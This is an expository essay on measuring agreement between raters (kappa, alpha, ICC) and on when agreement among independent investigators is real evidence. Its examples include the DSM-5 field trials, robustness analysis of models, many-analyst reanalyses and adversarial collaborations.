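Two readers each decide which of 100 emails from the rail company's general inbox are complaints. They agree that 40 are complaints and that another 40 are not. Each reader also labels 10 emails as complaints that the other does not, so they agree on 80 of the 100.

Some of this agreement could be luck. Each reader calls half the emails complaints, and two people who did that by tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

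κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. For the general inbox, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

The readers then sort 100 emails from the address the company advertises for complaints.

| | General inbox | Complaints inbox |
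|---|---|---|
| Both say complaint | 40 | 78 |
| Both say not a complaint | 40 | 2 |
| Only the first reader says complaint | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second reader says complaint | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 79% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Each reader now labels 88% of the emails "complaint", so chance agreement is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.789. That leaves little room for the readers to do better than chance, and they do only slightly better. Each labels 12 emails as not complaints, but they agree on only two of them. If they had chosen those 12 at random, they would have agreed on 1.4 on average.

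Less lopsided samples give less extreme results. *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2020) describes two judges deciding which studies to include in a review. They also agreed on 80%, with a kappa of 0.375. The 100 emails would give the same kappa if the raters agreed on 70 in one category and 10 in the other, and disagreed on 10 in each direction.

### Whether kappa is at fault

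Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. In the geospatial study, two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute but had a kappa of 0. This happens whenever one rater gives every item the same score, because observed agreement then equals chance agreement. For another attribute, the raters agreed on all 14 models, and the study again reported a kappa of 0. Kappa is actually undefined here, because chance agreement is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero.

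Kappa can be negative even when raters agree on most items. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which concerns summaries of legal reasoning, reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings that matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. Those figures would arise if one rater marked down one of 14 summaries by a point and the other rater marked down two different ones by a point.

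Some statisticians blame the kappa formula. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes Kilem Gwet's objection that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, as if the raters had assigned every one of them at random, which nobody believes. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compared kappa-like measures on a million two-by-two tables. It calls kappa a poor estimator and recommends Gwet's alternative, AC1, or an older measure called G. Both give 0.60 for the general inbox, the same as kappa. For the complaints inbox, G stays at 0.60 and AC1 rises to 0.75.

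Helena Kraemer and others reply that the problem is the sample, because when nearly all the items are alike, it is hard to show by any measure that raters can tell them apart. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) takes a similar view of its own results. It compared how AI systems from different providers fail when they make commercial recommendations, and found 95.1% agreement where 93.0% was expected by chance. It defends the resulting kappa of 0.29 as more honest than the raw percentage.

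Kraemer's side has the better argument about the complaints inbox. Between them, the two readers marked 22 of those emails as non-complaints, but they agreed on only 2 of the 22. The AC1 of 0.75 obscures this disagreement. The low kappa shows that this sample provides hardly any evidence that the readers can recognise a non-complaint. The company could get that evidence by adding more non-complaints to the sample. The low kappa does not show that the readers are incompetent, because the same people scored 0.60 on the other inbox.

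Publishing the whole table avoids much of the argument. Reporting agreement separately for each answer also helps. When one reader of the complaints inbox labels a message "complaint", the other agrees 89% of the time, but when one labels it "not a complaint", the other agrees only 17% of the time. That may be good enough for a company that just wants to forward complaints to the right office, but not for one that wants to find questions sent there by mistake.

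### Choosing a coefficient

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who sort every item into unordered categories. Other kinds of data need other coefficients:

| Data | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two raters, ordered categories | Weighted kappa |
| More than two raters, or missing ratings | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Scores on a numerical scale | Intraclass correlation |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. If readers grade complaints from 1 (mild) to 5 (furious), ordinary kappa penalizes ratings of 4 and 5 as heavily as ratings of 1 and 5. Linear weights penalize a four-point gap four times as much as a one-point gap, and quadratic weights penalize it sixteen times as much. In the geospatial study, the raters' disagreements about how easy the models were to access were all one level apart, and quadratic weighting gave a kappa of 0.912. Raters should choose the weights before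 they see the results, since the choice can raise or lower the score. For one count in the legal study, kappa was 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic ones.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements directly:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher decides how to measure the distance between two ratings, so alpha works for categories, ranks and numbers. It also works when some ratings are missing. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, gave each of 1,038 doctors two written cases from a set of nine. They used alpha because Cohen's kappa could not be applied to so many raters with so few cases in common.

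The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items. One version measures absolute agreement, which is lower if one rater always scores a point below another. Another version measures consistency and ignores constant differences between raters. If the astronomer Argelander had timed every star exactly 1.22 seconds later than Bessel, their timings would have had perfect consistency without absolute agreement. Absolute agreement matters when people will compare scores from different raters, as when two examiners mark different students. Researchers also need to say whether the figure applies to one rater or to the average of several, because averages are usually more reliable.

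### What counts as good agreement

Published scales give different verbal labels to the same score. *Validity and reliability of the Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview in Sub-Saharan Africa* uses a scale on which 0.50 is "moderate", and it acknowledges that the common cutoff of 0.60 is arbitrary. Psychiatrists testing a new diagnostic manual in 2013 called the same 0.50 "good". By Krippendorff's conventions for alpha, anything under 0.67 is poor.

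The level of agreement people need depends on what they will do with the ratings, so no calculation could settle which scale is right. A kappa of 0.50 might be fine for spotting trends in complaints but not for deciding who has an operation.

It is more useful to work out what a score means in practice. Suppose two raters each say "yes" to a share P of the items. If the first says yes to an item, the second also says yes with probability P + κ(1 − P). If the first says no, the second says yes with probability P(1 − κ). In the general inbox, where P is 0.5 and κ is 0.60, these probabilities are 80% and 20%. Someone who knows what the ratings are for can judge whether this agreement is good enough.

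### The DSM-5 field trials

Psychiatrists diagnose most disorders from what patients say and do, so they have argued for decades about how much agreement between clinicians is acceptable. Before publishing the DSM-5, the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, the American Psychiatric Association tested whether clinicians using the new criteria would give the same patient the same diagnosis.

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013) describes how 279 clinicians at 11 centres interviewed 2,246 patients, more than 86% of them twice. A different clinician did the second interview, between four hours and two weeks after the first, which was usually too soon for the disorder to have changed. The researchers assigned clinicians to patients at random and did not tell them about any previous diagnosis. They also sampled extra patients with rarer disorders, because agreement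 scores are hard to interpret when one category is much more common than the others. The clinicians received only the training that would be available to any clinician after the manual was published.

Agreement is harder to reach when two clinicians interview a patient separately than when they watch the same recording, because each clinician asks different questions and the patient may tell the second something they did not tell the first. Separate interviews are also a more realistic test, since a patient who changes doctor is interviewed again.

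*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) gives usable results for 23 diagnoses. It rates five as very good (0.60 to 0.79), nine as good (0.40 to 0.59), six as questionable (0.20 to 0.39) and three as unacceptable. These are some of the results for adults:

| Diagnosis | Kappa, all sites | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (such as dementia) | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.88 |
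| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 |

The result for major depression attracted the most criticism, because the diagnosis is so common and its criteria had not changed since the previous edition. In *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views on the manual, Florian Seemüller called the reliability of the diagnosis "very disappointing".

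The researchers suggest that many patients qualified for several diagnoses. One clinician might diagnose depression, anxiety, alcohol use disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder, while another diagnoses only post-traumatic stress disorder because they think it covers all the symptoms. The two would agree about post-traumatic stress disorder but disagree about depression, which fits the pattern at the Houston site. If this is the main reason for the disagreement, clinicians should agree much better about depression in patients without post-traumatic stress disorder, and the researchers could check that.

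The trial report also argues that earlier field trials made the manual look more reliable than it was. The trials for the third edition, in 1980, reported an overall kappa of 0.72, but many diagnoses had fewer than six patients, and for a third of the patients both clinicians rated the same interview. The trials for the fourth edition used carefully selected patients and highly trained clinicians. One would expect lower scores with ordinary patients in ordinary clinics.

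Boberg and colleagues object that psychiatrists have also lowered the standard. In the 1970s Robert Spitzer and Joseph Fleiss called a kappa satisfactory only if it was above 0.7, but a kappa of 0.40 counts as good on the 2013 scale.

The design explains why the scores fell, but the scores are still too low. About 30% of patients at the adult sites that tested the major depression diagnosis had the disorder. With a kappa of 0.28, if one clinician diagnoses depression, there is only about a 50% chance that a second clinician will too. If the first clinician does not diagnose it, the chance that the second will is still about 22%. For post-traumatic stress disorder, the corresponding figures are about 82% and 15%. However a kappa of 0.28 is labelled, a patient about to start a long treatment for depression would have good reason to want a second opinion.

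Rarity does not explain the poor agreement on depression, and it does not always prevent high agreement. At the Toronto site, only 4% of patients had borderline personality disorder, and its kappa was 0.75. In Houston, where it was twice as common, the kappa was 0.34. For mild neurocognitive disorder, the kappa was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at the University of California, Los Angeles. A kappa therefore measures agreement between particular clinicians applying a set of criteria to particular patients, and may not apply elsewhere.

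Part of the problem may be the free-form interview. Weiyi Xie and colleagues pooled 46 studies of standardised interviews, in which clinicians work through set questions. According to HealthDay's *diagnostic interviews may not be reliable for behavioral health diagnoses* (2026), repeat interviews had an average kappa of 0.65 for mental disorders. These studies and the field trials used different patients, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a stricter procedure can help. Few ordinary clinics use such interviews, so most would have to change how they work to benefit.

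### Nine evaluators and a neural network

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that answers questions about what the individual parts of a neural network do. As a side check, nine evaluators, some experts and some beginners, rated its explanations of a network that generates faces. They scored qualities such as correctness and usefulness from 1 to 5, producing 315 evaluations.

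The average rating was high, at 4.01, but the evaluators agreed only about as much as they would by chance. Averaged over seven qualities, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.021, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was −0.022. Pairs of evaluators gave identical ratings 32.1% of the time and ratings within one point of each other 78.4% of the time.

Chouman and colleagues attribute the low coefficients to differences in strictness. Experts gave lower ratings than beginners, so the evaluators supposedly agreed in substance but used the scale differently. The paper treats the 78.4% as evidence of "strong practical consistency".

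Experts averaged 3.76 and beginners 4.17, a gap too small to explain such low agreement. If ratings differed only because experts were stricter, and experts never gave a higher rating than beginners, an expert and a beginner would still give identical ratings at least 59% of the time, and two beginners always would. Evaluators with the same expertise may also differ in strictness. Chouman and colleagues could test this by subtracting each evaluator's average from their ratings and computing alpha again. If strictness was the problem, alpha should rise sharply.

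Chance explains the figures much better. A Fleiss' kappa of −0.022 with 32.1% identical ratings implies that chance alone would produce about 34%. The within-one-point figure is also about what chance would give, because most of the ratings were near the top of a short scale. Suppose that 1% of ratings are 1s, 6% are 2s, 16% are 3s, 45% are 4s and 32% are 5s. These percentages are invented, but they give the same average rating, 4.01. Two people who picked ratings at random in these proportions, without reading the explanations, would match 33% of the time and be within one point 79% of the time.

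Another problem with the within-one-point argument is that some coefficients, including the intraclass correlation, already treat a one-point gap as minor. The intraclass correlation was still only 0.066 for a single evaluator and 0.377 for the average of all nine. Even the higher value is poor by the benchmark Chouman and colleagues cite.

They also argue that the evaluators agreed about which qualities were better and worse, citing Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). W was 0.260 for the face network and 0.083 for a second network, which classifies images. If nine people ranked the qualities at random, W would average about 0.11, so there is some sign of shared rankings for the face network and none for the second. Beginners also rated the second network's explanations higher for trustworthiness than for coherence, which contradicts the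 paper's claim that all groups rated coherence among the best qualities and trustworthiness among the worst.

Agreement may also be low because the explanations were all about equally good, which would leave the evaluators little to agree about, as in the complaints inbox. The favourable average could then be right even though the ratings don't show which explanations are better. Researchers could test this by mixing in some deliberately false explanations. If evaluators consistently marked them down, agreement would rise, and the high ratings for the rest would be stronger evidence of quality. If they gave the false ones a 4 as well, the average of 4.01 would be very weak evidence that the explanations are good.

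### When raters agree on the wrong answer

Even perfect agreement would not show that the evaluators were right. Suppose the rail company's codebook classifies every email containing "late" as a complaint. Two careful readers who follow this rule will get a kappa of 1, but both will misclassify "Sorry for my late reply". Training can improve agreement by teaching everyone the same mistake. The report on the DSM-5 trials makes a similar point about fever, which clinicians can detect reliably even though it doesn't indicate any one disease.

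Disagreement between readers limits how accurate they can be. If each email has one right answer and two readers disagree on 20 emails out of 100, at least one of them is wrong on each of the 20, so their average accuracy can't be above 90%. Their agreement on the other 80 doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy, because both could be wrong about all of them.

The most common answer among raters can be wrong. In Boberg and colleagues' study, pairs of doctors chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance, and alpha was 0.48. Overall, 66% of the diagnoses matched a reference diagnosis that senior psychiatrists had agreed on beforehand. But in two of the nine cases, the most common diagnosis differed from the reference. In one, 41% of doctors chose obsessive–compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia, the reference diagnosis. In the other, 45% chose a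 personality disorder and 43% chose schizophrenia. If the reference was right, a vote would have given the wrong answer in both cases.

A smaller group of experts chose the reference diagnoses, also by agreement. Boberg and colleagues accept this and call the diagnoses points of comparison rather than a definitive truth. To measure accuracy properly, researchers need some items whose answers they know from another source, such as a laboratory test, the later course of an illness or a deliberately planted fault. Adding more raters with the same training would make the agreement score more precise but would not reveal an error they share.

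### Disagreements worth keeping

Researchers often settle disagreements between raters by discussion or a vote and publish only the final labels. This makes sense when a rater made a mistake or the codebook had a gap. But some items support more than one reading, and readers can't see that from a single label.

Boberg and colleagues found that nearly all the doctors recognised a typical case of obsessive–compulsive disorder (92%) or bipolar disorder (94%). The doctors disagreed most about the four cases whose reference diagnosis was schizophrenia or the related schizotypal disorder. In one of these, 38% chose schizotypal disorder, 21% autism, 13% schizophrenia, 10% depression and 8% obsessive–compulsive disorder. Experience made no significant difference to how well doctors agreed, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

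Boberg and colleagues suggest that doctors gave different weight to different symptoms, for example by focusing on a patient's obsessions and underweighting signs of psychosis. The classification they used, the ICD-10, ranks some disorders above others when a patient has symptoms of both, and not every doctor applied the ranking. Better training could fix that. But it would also remove evidence that the cases lie near a boundary where the classification works badly, which the people revising it would want to know.

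To tell slips from real differences in interpretation, researchers can ask the same raters to judge some items again a few weeks later, without their earlier answers. A slip will usually disappear, whereas someone who reads the case differently will probably give the same answer. Researchers can then correct the slips and publish the remaining disagreements as they stand. For that first case, reporting "41% obsessive–compulsive disorder, 37% schizophrenia" is more informative than reporting either diagnosis alone.

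## Judging whether independent investigators really converge

Researchers often treat convergence, meaning agreement among investigators who worked separately, as evidence for their shared conclusion. It is good evidence only if the investigators would probably have disagreed had they been wrong. Research teams that share a method or a dataset can agree on a wrong conclusion, just as doctors with the same training can agree on a wrong diagnosis.

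### What a majority adds

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting a majority. His jury theorem applies to votes on a question with two possible answers. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters err independently, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

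Suppose three independent investigators are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven investigators, the figure is about 92%. But if each of the three is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time, which is worse than any one of them.

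Unanimity is better evidence than a bare majority. The three investigators are all right 34.3% of the time and all wrong 2.7% of the time, so when they all agree, they are right about 93% of the time.

If they always err together, however, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and their agreement adds no evidence. Most real groups fall in between. Suppose misleading data lead everyone to the wrong answer on a fifth of the questions. On the rest, each investigator is independently right 87.5% of the time, so each is still right 70% of the time overall. A majority of three is then right about 77% of the time, and adding more investigators cannot raise that above 80%.

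### Agreement among different models

The biologist Richard Levins applied similar reasoning to models in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Every model of an ecosystem leaves things out, so a modeller can't easily tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed studying a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways but share a biological assumption. If they give similar results, the result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one model. Levins summarised this as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" and called such a result a robust theorem.

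A surprising claim about pesticides makes a good example. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, starts with a simple model of prey (V) and predators (P):

dV/dt = gV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here g is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a is how readily predators catch prey, and b is how efficiently they turn prey into offspring. Setting both equations to zero gives the average populations, V = m/(ab) and P = g/a.

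Suppose g = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.01 and b = 0.1. On average there are 500 prey and 100 predators. A pesticide that harms both species might lower g to 0.8 and raise m to 0.7. The averages are then 700 prey and 80 predators. Prey increase even though the pesticide harms them, because the predators now die faster and need more prey to sustain their population.

The result might be a quirk of the equations, which let the prey multiply without limit when there are no predators. Adding a limit of 2,000 prey removes the model's endless cycles, so those were an artefact of the original equations. But the pesticide still raises the prey from 500 to 700 and lowers the predators from 75 to 52. Weisberg reports that the prey also gain relative to the predators in a model that limits how much predators can eat.

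Levins also described two models that agreed without giving a trustworthy result. Both implied that species which can multiply faster have smaller average populations. But in both models, a high growth rate also made a population crash faster when it was too large, which isn't part of what fast growth means. A small change to one of the models, such as adding an outside predator, can reverse the result. If there is room for 1,000 animals and the predator removes 10% of the population per unit of time, the steady population is 500 at a growth rate of 0.2 and 800 at a growth rate of 0.5.

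### Twelve models that shared their mistakes

The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to measurements, experiments and the senses. We trust that a table is there partly because we can both see and touch it. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), he describes a four-step procedure: examining several independent ways of reaching a result, looking for what stays the same, finding out how far the agreement extends, and explaining where it fails.

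Some arithmetic shows why he preferred several short arguments to one long one. A ten-step argument with a 10% chance of error at each step is free of error only 35% of the time. Three arguments that each have a 10% chance of failing will all fail only one time in a thousand. The second calculation depends on the arguments failing independently, and Wimsatt warned that failures of independence are hard to detect.

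His main example is group selection, or natural selection between groups. A colony with a useful trait might outlast or outbreed its neighbours. In 1978 the biologist Michael Wade reviewed twelve mathematical models, and nearly all predicted that group selection would rarely matter. Their agreement looked impressive because the models differed in many of their assumptions. But in Wade's laboratory experiments on flour beetles, group selection was strong enough to overcome opposing individual selection under a wide range of conditions.

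Wade reexamined the models and found five common, biologically unrealistic assumptions that each made group selection look weaker. Every model included at least three of them, and five models included all five. One assumption was that groups differ in how long they survive but not in how fast they produce new groups, although biologists had long known that differences in reproduction matter more.

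Wimsatt blames the modellers' shared assumptions on a habit of treating groups as mere collections of individuals. Supporters and sceptics of group selection had both learned this habit. Hostility to group selection does not explain the assumptions, since some of the modellers were sympathetic to it. A survey of their opinions would have shown what looked like a healthy variety of views, but not this shared preconception.

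### Whether agreement among models is evidence at all

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober turned this worry into a general objection in 1993. If at least one of a set of models is true, any result they all imply must also be true. But modellers usually know that every model is false in some respect, or don't know whether any is true. The models may then agree because of an assumption they share rather than a fact about the world. Orzack and Sober also objected that comparing models involves no new observations, so it is an odd way to confirm a claim about nature.

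Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that the models are supposed to share a core, C, and differ in their other parts, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C implies a result, R, when combined with each admissible alternative, then C implies R by itself. Modellers can seldom try every alternative, but the more varied the ones they try, the more confident they can be that R comes from C. They still need observation to choose a plausible core and to test the prediction.

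On this account, the conclusion is only that a real system with the core structure will usually show the result. The twelve group-selection models may have supported a true claim, that group selection is weak wherever their shared assumptions hold. The mistake was to conclude that it is weak in general. Weisberg likewise thinks that to apply such a theorem to a real case, we must know that the core structure is present and that nothing else overrides it.

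McLoone, Orzack and Sober renewed the criticism in 2025. They argued that if a model implies a result, the implication is a logical truth, and standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start. Learning it therefore can't raise anyone's confidence in anything. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, replies that real modellers don't know all the consequences of their assumptions in advance. Someone who has derived the pesticide result only for prey that cannot hide may suspect that the result depends on that assumption. Deriving it again for prey that can take cover removes the suspicion, and the modeller can reasonably become more confident that the core is responsible.

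Lehtinen grants that this does not make R fit any observation better. It can support R indirectly, because once modellers know that a false assumption is irrelevant to R, evidence for the core also supports R. This seems correct, and Orzack and Sober are still right to warn against treating agreement among models as a substitute for observation.

Dethier argues in *The Unity of Robustness* that agreement among models supports a conclusion in the same way as agreement among experiments, and that the strength of the support depends on the same factors. Experiments can also share a fault, such as a badly calibrated thermometer. One difference in practice is that modellers write their assumptions down, so a critic such as Wade can go through them, while experimenters may not know what theirs are.

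### How many investigators a group is worth

For numerical estimates there is a simple way to calculate how much independence a group has lost. Suppose n investigators estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For independent investigators, r is 0 and the variance is σ²/n. The group's average is therefore as precise as the average of a smaller number of independent investigators, which is

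effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Investigators | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| Upper limit | none | 10 | 3.3 |

When the correlation between investigators is 0.3, going from ten to a hundred adds the equivalent of about half an independent investigator. Ten investigators with a correlation of 0.1 provide more independent evidence than a hundred with a correlation of 0.3, so an organiser with a limited budget should usually seek different kinds of investigator before adding more of them.

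The formula does not account for shared bias, an error common to all the investigators. Suppose a hundred surveyors measure a 100-metre field with tapes that have all stretched by 1%, so the tapes read about 99 metres. If each surveyor also makes independent errors of about half a metre, their average will be within a few centimetres of 99. Adding more surveyors would make the average more precise but would not bring it closer to 100.

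A constant bias doesn't show up in r either. Correlation measures whether errors rise and fall together, and a constant error doesn't vary, so these surveyors have a correlation of 0 and an effective number of 100. As with raters, including some questions with known answers, such as the length of a field measured by satellite, can reveal either a bias or a correlation.

### Reanalysing a hundred published studies

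Many-analyst studies let researchers observe convergence directly. In the original red-card study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), 29 teams analysed the same football data. Twenty found a statistically significant bias against players with darker skin and nine did not. In a brain-imaging study by Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on the same scans. No two teams processed the data in the same way, and on average about a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority on a hypothesis.

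The organisers of these projects and of the later immigration study each chose one dataset, and they may have chosen ones that left analysts unusually free in how they analysed the data. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and many other researchers tried to find out what is typical. They drew 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 from a stratified random sample of articles in 62 journals, and picked one claim from each study. 457 analysts then carried out 504 reanalyses, at least five for each study.

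Every analyst worked alone on the original data, ran any analyses they liked and decided whether the data supported the claim. Each also produced a single statistical result that the organisers could compare with one in the original paper. For this result, analysts sometimes received instructions, such as which cases to include, but they still chose their own statistical methods. Other researchers then judged whether the analyses were acceptable.

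Where possible, the organisers converted the results to Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. On an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15 points, a d of 0.05 is less than one point and a d of 0.20 is three points.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reanalyses that reached the original conclusion | 74% |
| Reanalyses that found no effect or were inconclusive | 24% |
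| Reanalyses that found the opposite effect | 2% |
| Effect sizes within 0.05 of the original | 34% |
| Effect sizes within 0.20 of the original | 57% |
| Studies in which all analysts supported the original claim | 34% |
| Studies in which more than half the analysts supported it | 80% |

### Why the figures differ

The two 34% figures match by coincidence. One is a share of 396 individual effect sizes, and the other is a share of 100 studies.

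Effect sizes agree less often than conclusions because 0.05 is a strict tolerance. The median effect was 0.43 in the original studies and 0.35 in the reanalyses. An analyst who found 0.35 where the original paper had 0.43 would normally support the same claim, but the result would fall outside the tolerance. The two agreement rates also come from different tasks. An analyst could weigh several analyses before reaching a conclusion but had to submit a single analysis for the effect size.

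All five analysts supported the original claim in 34% of studies. If each reanalysis had an independent 74% chance of supporting it, that share would have been only about 22%, so the disagreements were concentrated in certain studies. About 133 reanalyses failed to support the original claim, spread over 66 studies, or roughly two for each. Some claims seem to hold up under almost any reasonable analysis, while others depend heavily on which analysis is chosen.

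In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, 44% of the effect sizes for experiments fell within 0.05 of the original, compared with 28% for observational studies. Someone analysing an experiment usually has fewer variables to adjust for. Analysts who rated their statistical expertise more highly were no more likely to agree with the original results, though nearly all rated themselves fairly high.

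The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects, with a mean of 0.49 compared with 0.73 originally. Aczel and colleagues note that either the original authors or the reanalysts could have been biased. We have good reason to suspect the original results, because the claims came from statistically significant findings. If authors and journals prefer analyses that produce such findings, other analyses of the same data will on average find smaller effects.

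In *Analytical method has impact on the findings*, the Max Planck Society's summary of the project, Aczel says the results do not cast doubt on the credibility of earlier research. That is fair for the third of studies where everyone agreed, and perhaps for many others. But readers should now be less confident in the fifth of studies where no majority supported the published claim.

### What shared data cannot test

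All the analysts of a study worked from the same records, so if an interviewer had misheard answers, or the people who agreed to take part were unusual, every analysis would have been affected. Unanimous support in this project shows that a claim holds up under different analyses of its data, but not that the data are sound.

The selection of studies may also have made agreement look more common than it is. The organisers excluded papers whose data they could not obtain or whose results they could not reproduce by repeating the original analysis. Claims in those papers may well be more fragile than claims in the papers they kept.

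Aczel and colleagues deliberately gave the analysts the original papers as well, so the analysts knew the published answer. Many papers mix their theory with their methods, and removing the methods could have made the claim unclear. The published analysis may have influenced some analysts, and others may have looked for a different result because scientists like to find something new. The organisers cannot tell how far these influences cancelled out. Future projects could give half the analysts the full paper and the other half only a statement of the claim, then compare how often each half agrees with the original.

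### Two anthropologists in one village

Investigators who each gather their own evidence can test much more than the analysis, but they are harder to compare when they disagree. Robert Redfield, an American anthropologist, lived in the Mexican village of Tepoztlán in 1926 and 1927. His 1930 book portrayed a fairly harmonious community with a rich ceremonial life. Oscar Lewis began work there in 1943 with a team of assistants, and his 1951 book described poverty, envy, distrust and violence.

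Change in the village may account for some of the difference between Redfield's and Lewis's descriptions, but probably not most of it. About seventeen years separated their visits, and in that time a road had connected Tepoztlán with the nearest city. But Lewis found evidence of serious conflict in the 1920s too, and fighting in the area had forced Redfield to move his own family out during his fieldwork.

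Redfield later suggested another explanation. In *The Little Community* (1955), he wrote that the hidden question behind his own book was "What do these people enjoy?" and behind Lewis's, "What do these people suffer from?" If so, the books may not contradict each other, because a village can have both good festivals and bitter quarrels over land. Redfield also accepted that Lewis had established some unpleasant facts about the village.

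Lewis put more weight on preconceptions. He thought Redfield had overlooked conflict because of his interest in the "folk society", Redfield's term for a small, traditional and closely knit community. Lewis's own interests, including poverty and family tensions, may have led him to overlook contentment.

These last two explanations are hard to separate, since someone who expects harmony is more likely to ask what people enjoy. The choice of question probably explains most of the contrast in tone. It is a weaker excuse for the gaps in Redfield's book, because readers would expect a general account of a village to mention violence if it was common. To find where the differences arose, a third researcher could list specific questions, such as how often land disputes ended in court, and search both men's field notes for answers. If the notes match where the books differ, the difference arose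 in the writing. If the notes differ too, either the two men observed selectively or the village had changed, and court records from the 1920s could help to decide which.

Wimsatt recommends using such a mismatch to learn about both the object and the instruments. If two instruments give different readings of the same object, an investigator can ask what sort of object would produce both. Averaging the readings can destroy that information. In one of his examples, scientists combined several pictures of Mars to remove random noise, and also removed the moon Deimos because it was in a different place in each picture. They could restore it only because they already knew it was there. Similarly, averaging the two accounts of Tepoztlán would produce a picture of a moderately contented village, which matches neither account.

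Redfield and Lewis disagreed about so much that the points they agree on are more persuasive. Both describe a village divided into barrios, neighbourhoods that each had a chapel and a festival for its patron saint. Neither man's outlook gave him a special reason to invent the barrios.

### Opponents who design a test together

Redfield and Lewis argued about the village after both had published. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree instead design a study together and state in advance which results would count against each side. The organisers can then be fairly sure that the participants hold different preconceptions.

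In a large example, published in *Nature* in 2025, the Cogitate Consortium tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. Integrated information theory links consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system, taken as a whole, affect one another, and its supporters expect the back of the brain to matter most.

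Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions before data collection began. People would look at images shown for between half a second and a second and a half. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active, and in synchrony with one another, for as long as the image was visible. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front when the image appeared and another when it vanished. Researchers who were not committed to either theory then recorded the brain activity of 256 people, using three techniques.

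Each theory had some success and at least one clear failure. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image, but the researchers did not find the predicted lasting synchrony there. The front of the brain carried some information about what people saw, but mostly did not show the predicted burst of activity when the image vanished.

The leading supporters of the two theories did not give them up. The study still made progress, because each theory now has a failed prediction that its own supporters had accepted as a fair test. Supporters can change their theory or argue that the recordings missed something, but they can't easily call the test irrelevant.

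Opponents can still share a mistake. Both sides relied on the same recordings, so both could be misled if the techniques were poor at detecting brief or weak activity. Both theories could also be wrong, and a contest between them provides little evidence about a third. The method works best when the opponents disagree about whatever might bias the result. It takes a lot of time and goodwill to set up, so it makes most sense for a long-running dispute in which each side already distrusts the other's experiments.

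### A checklist for independence

Anyone using agreement as evidence can ask what the investigators had in common. Here are five questions, with answers for the analysts in the 2026 *Nature* project and for Redfield and Lewis.

| Question | Analysts of one study | Redfield and Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Did they use the same data? | Yes | No, each did his own fieldwork |
| Did they use the same instruments? | Same measurements, but their own choice of statistics | Both watched and interviewed people; Lewis added psychological tests |
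| Did they have the same training? | Partly; all had experience of statistical analysis | Partly; both were American anthropologists |
| Did the same funder pay them, and did it care about the answer? | The project offered a flat fee, whatever they found | No, they had different sponsors |
| Did they know each other's answers? | They had the original paper but worked separately from one another | Lewis had read Redfield; Redfield worked first |

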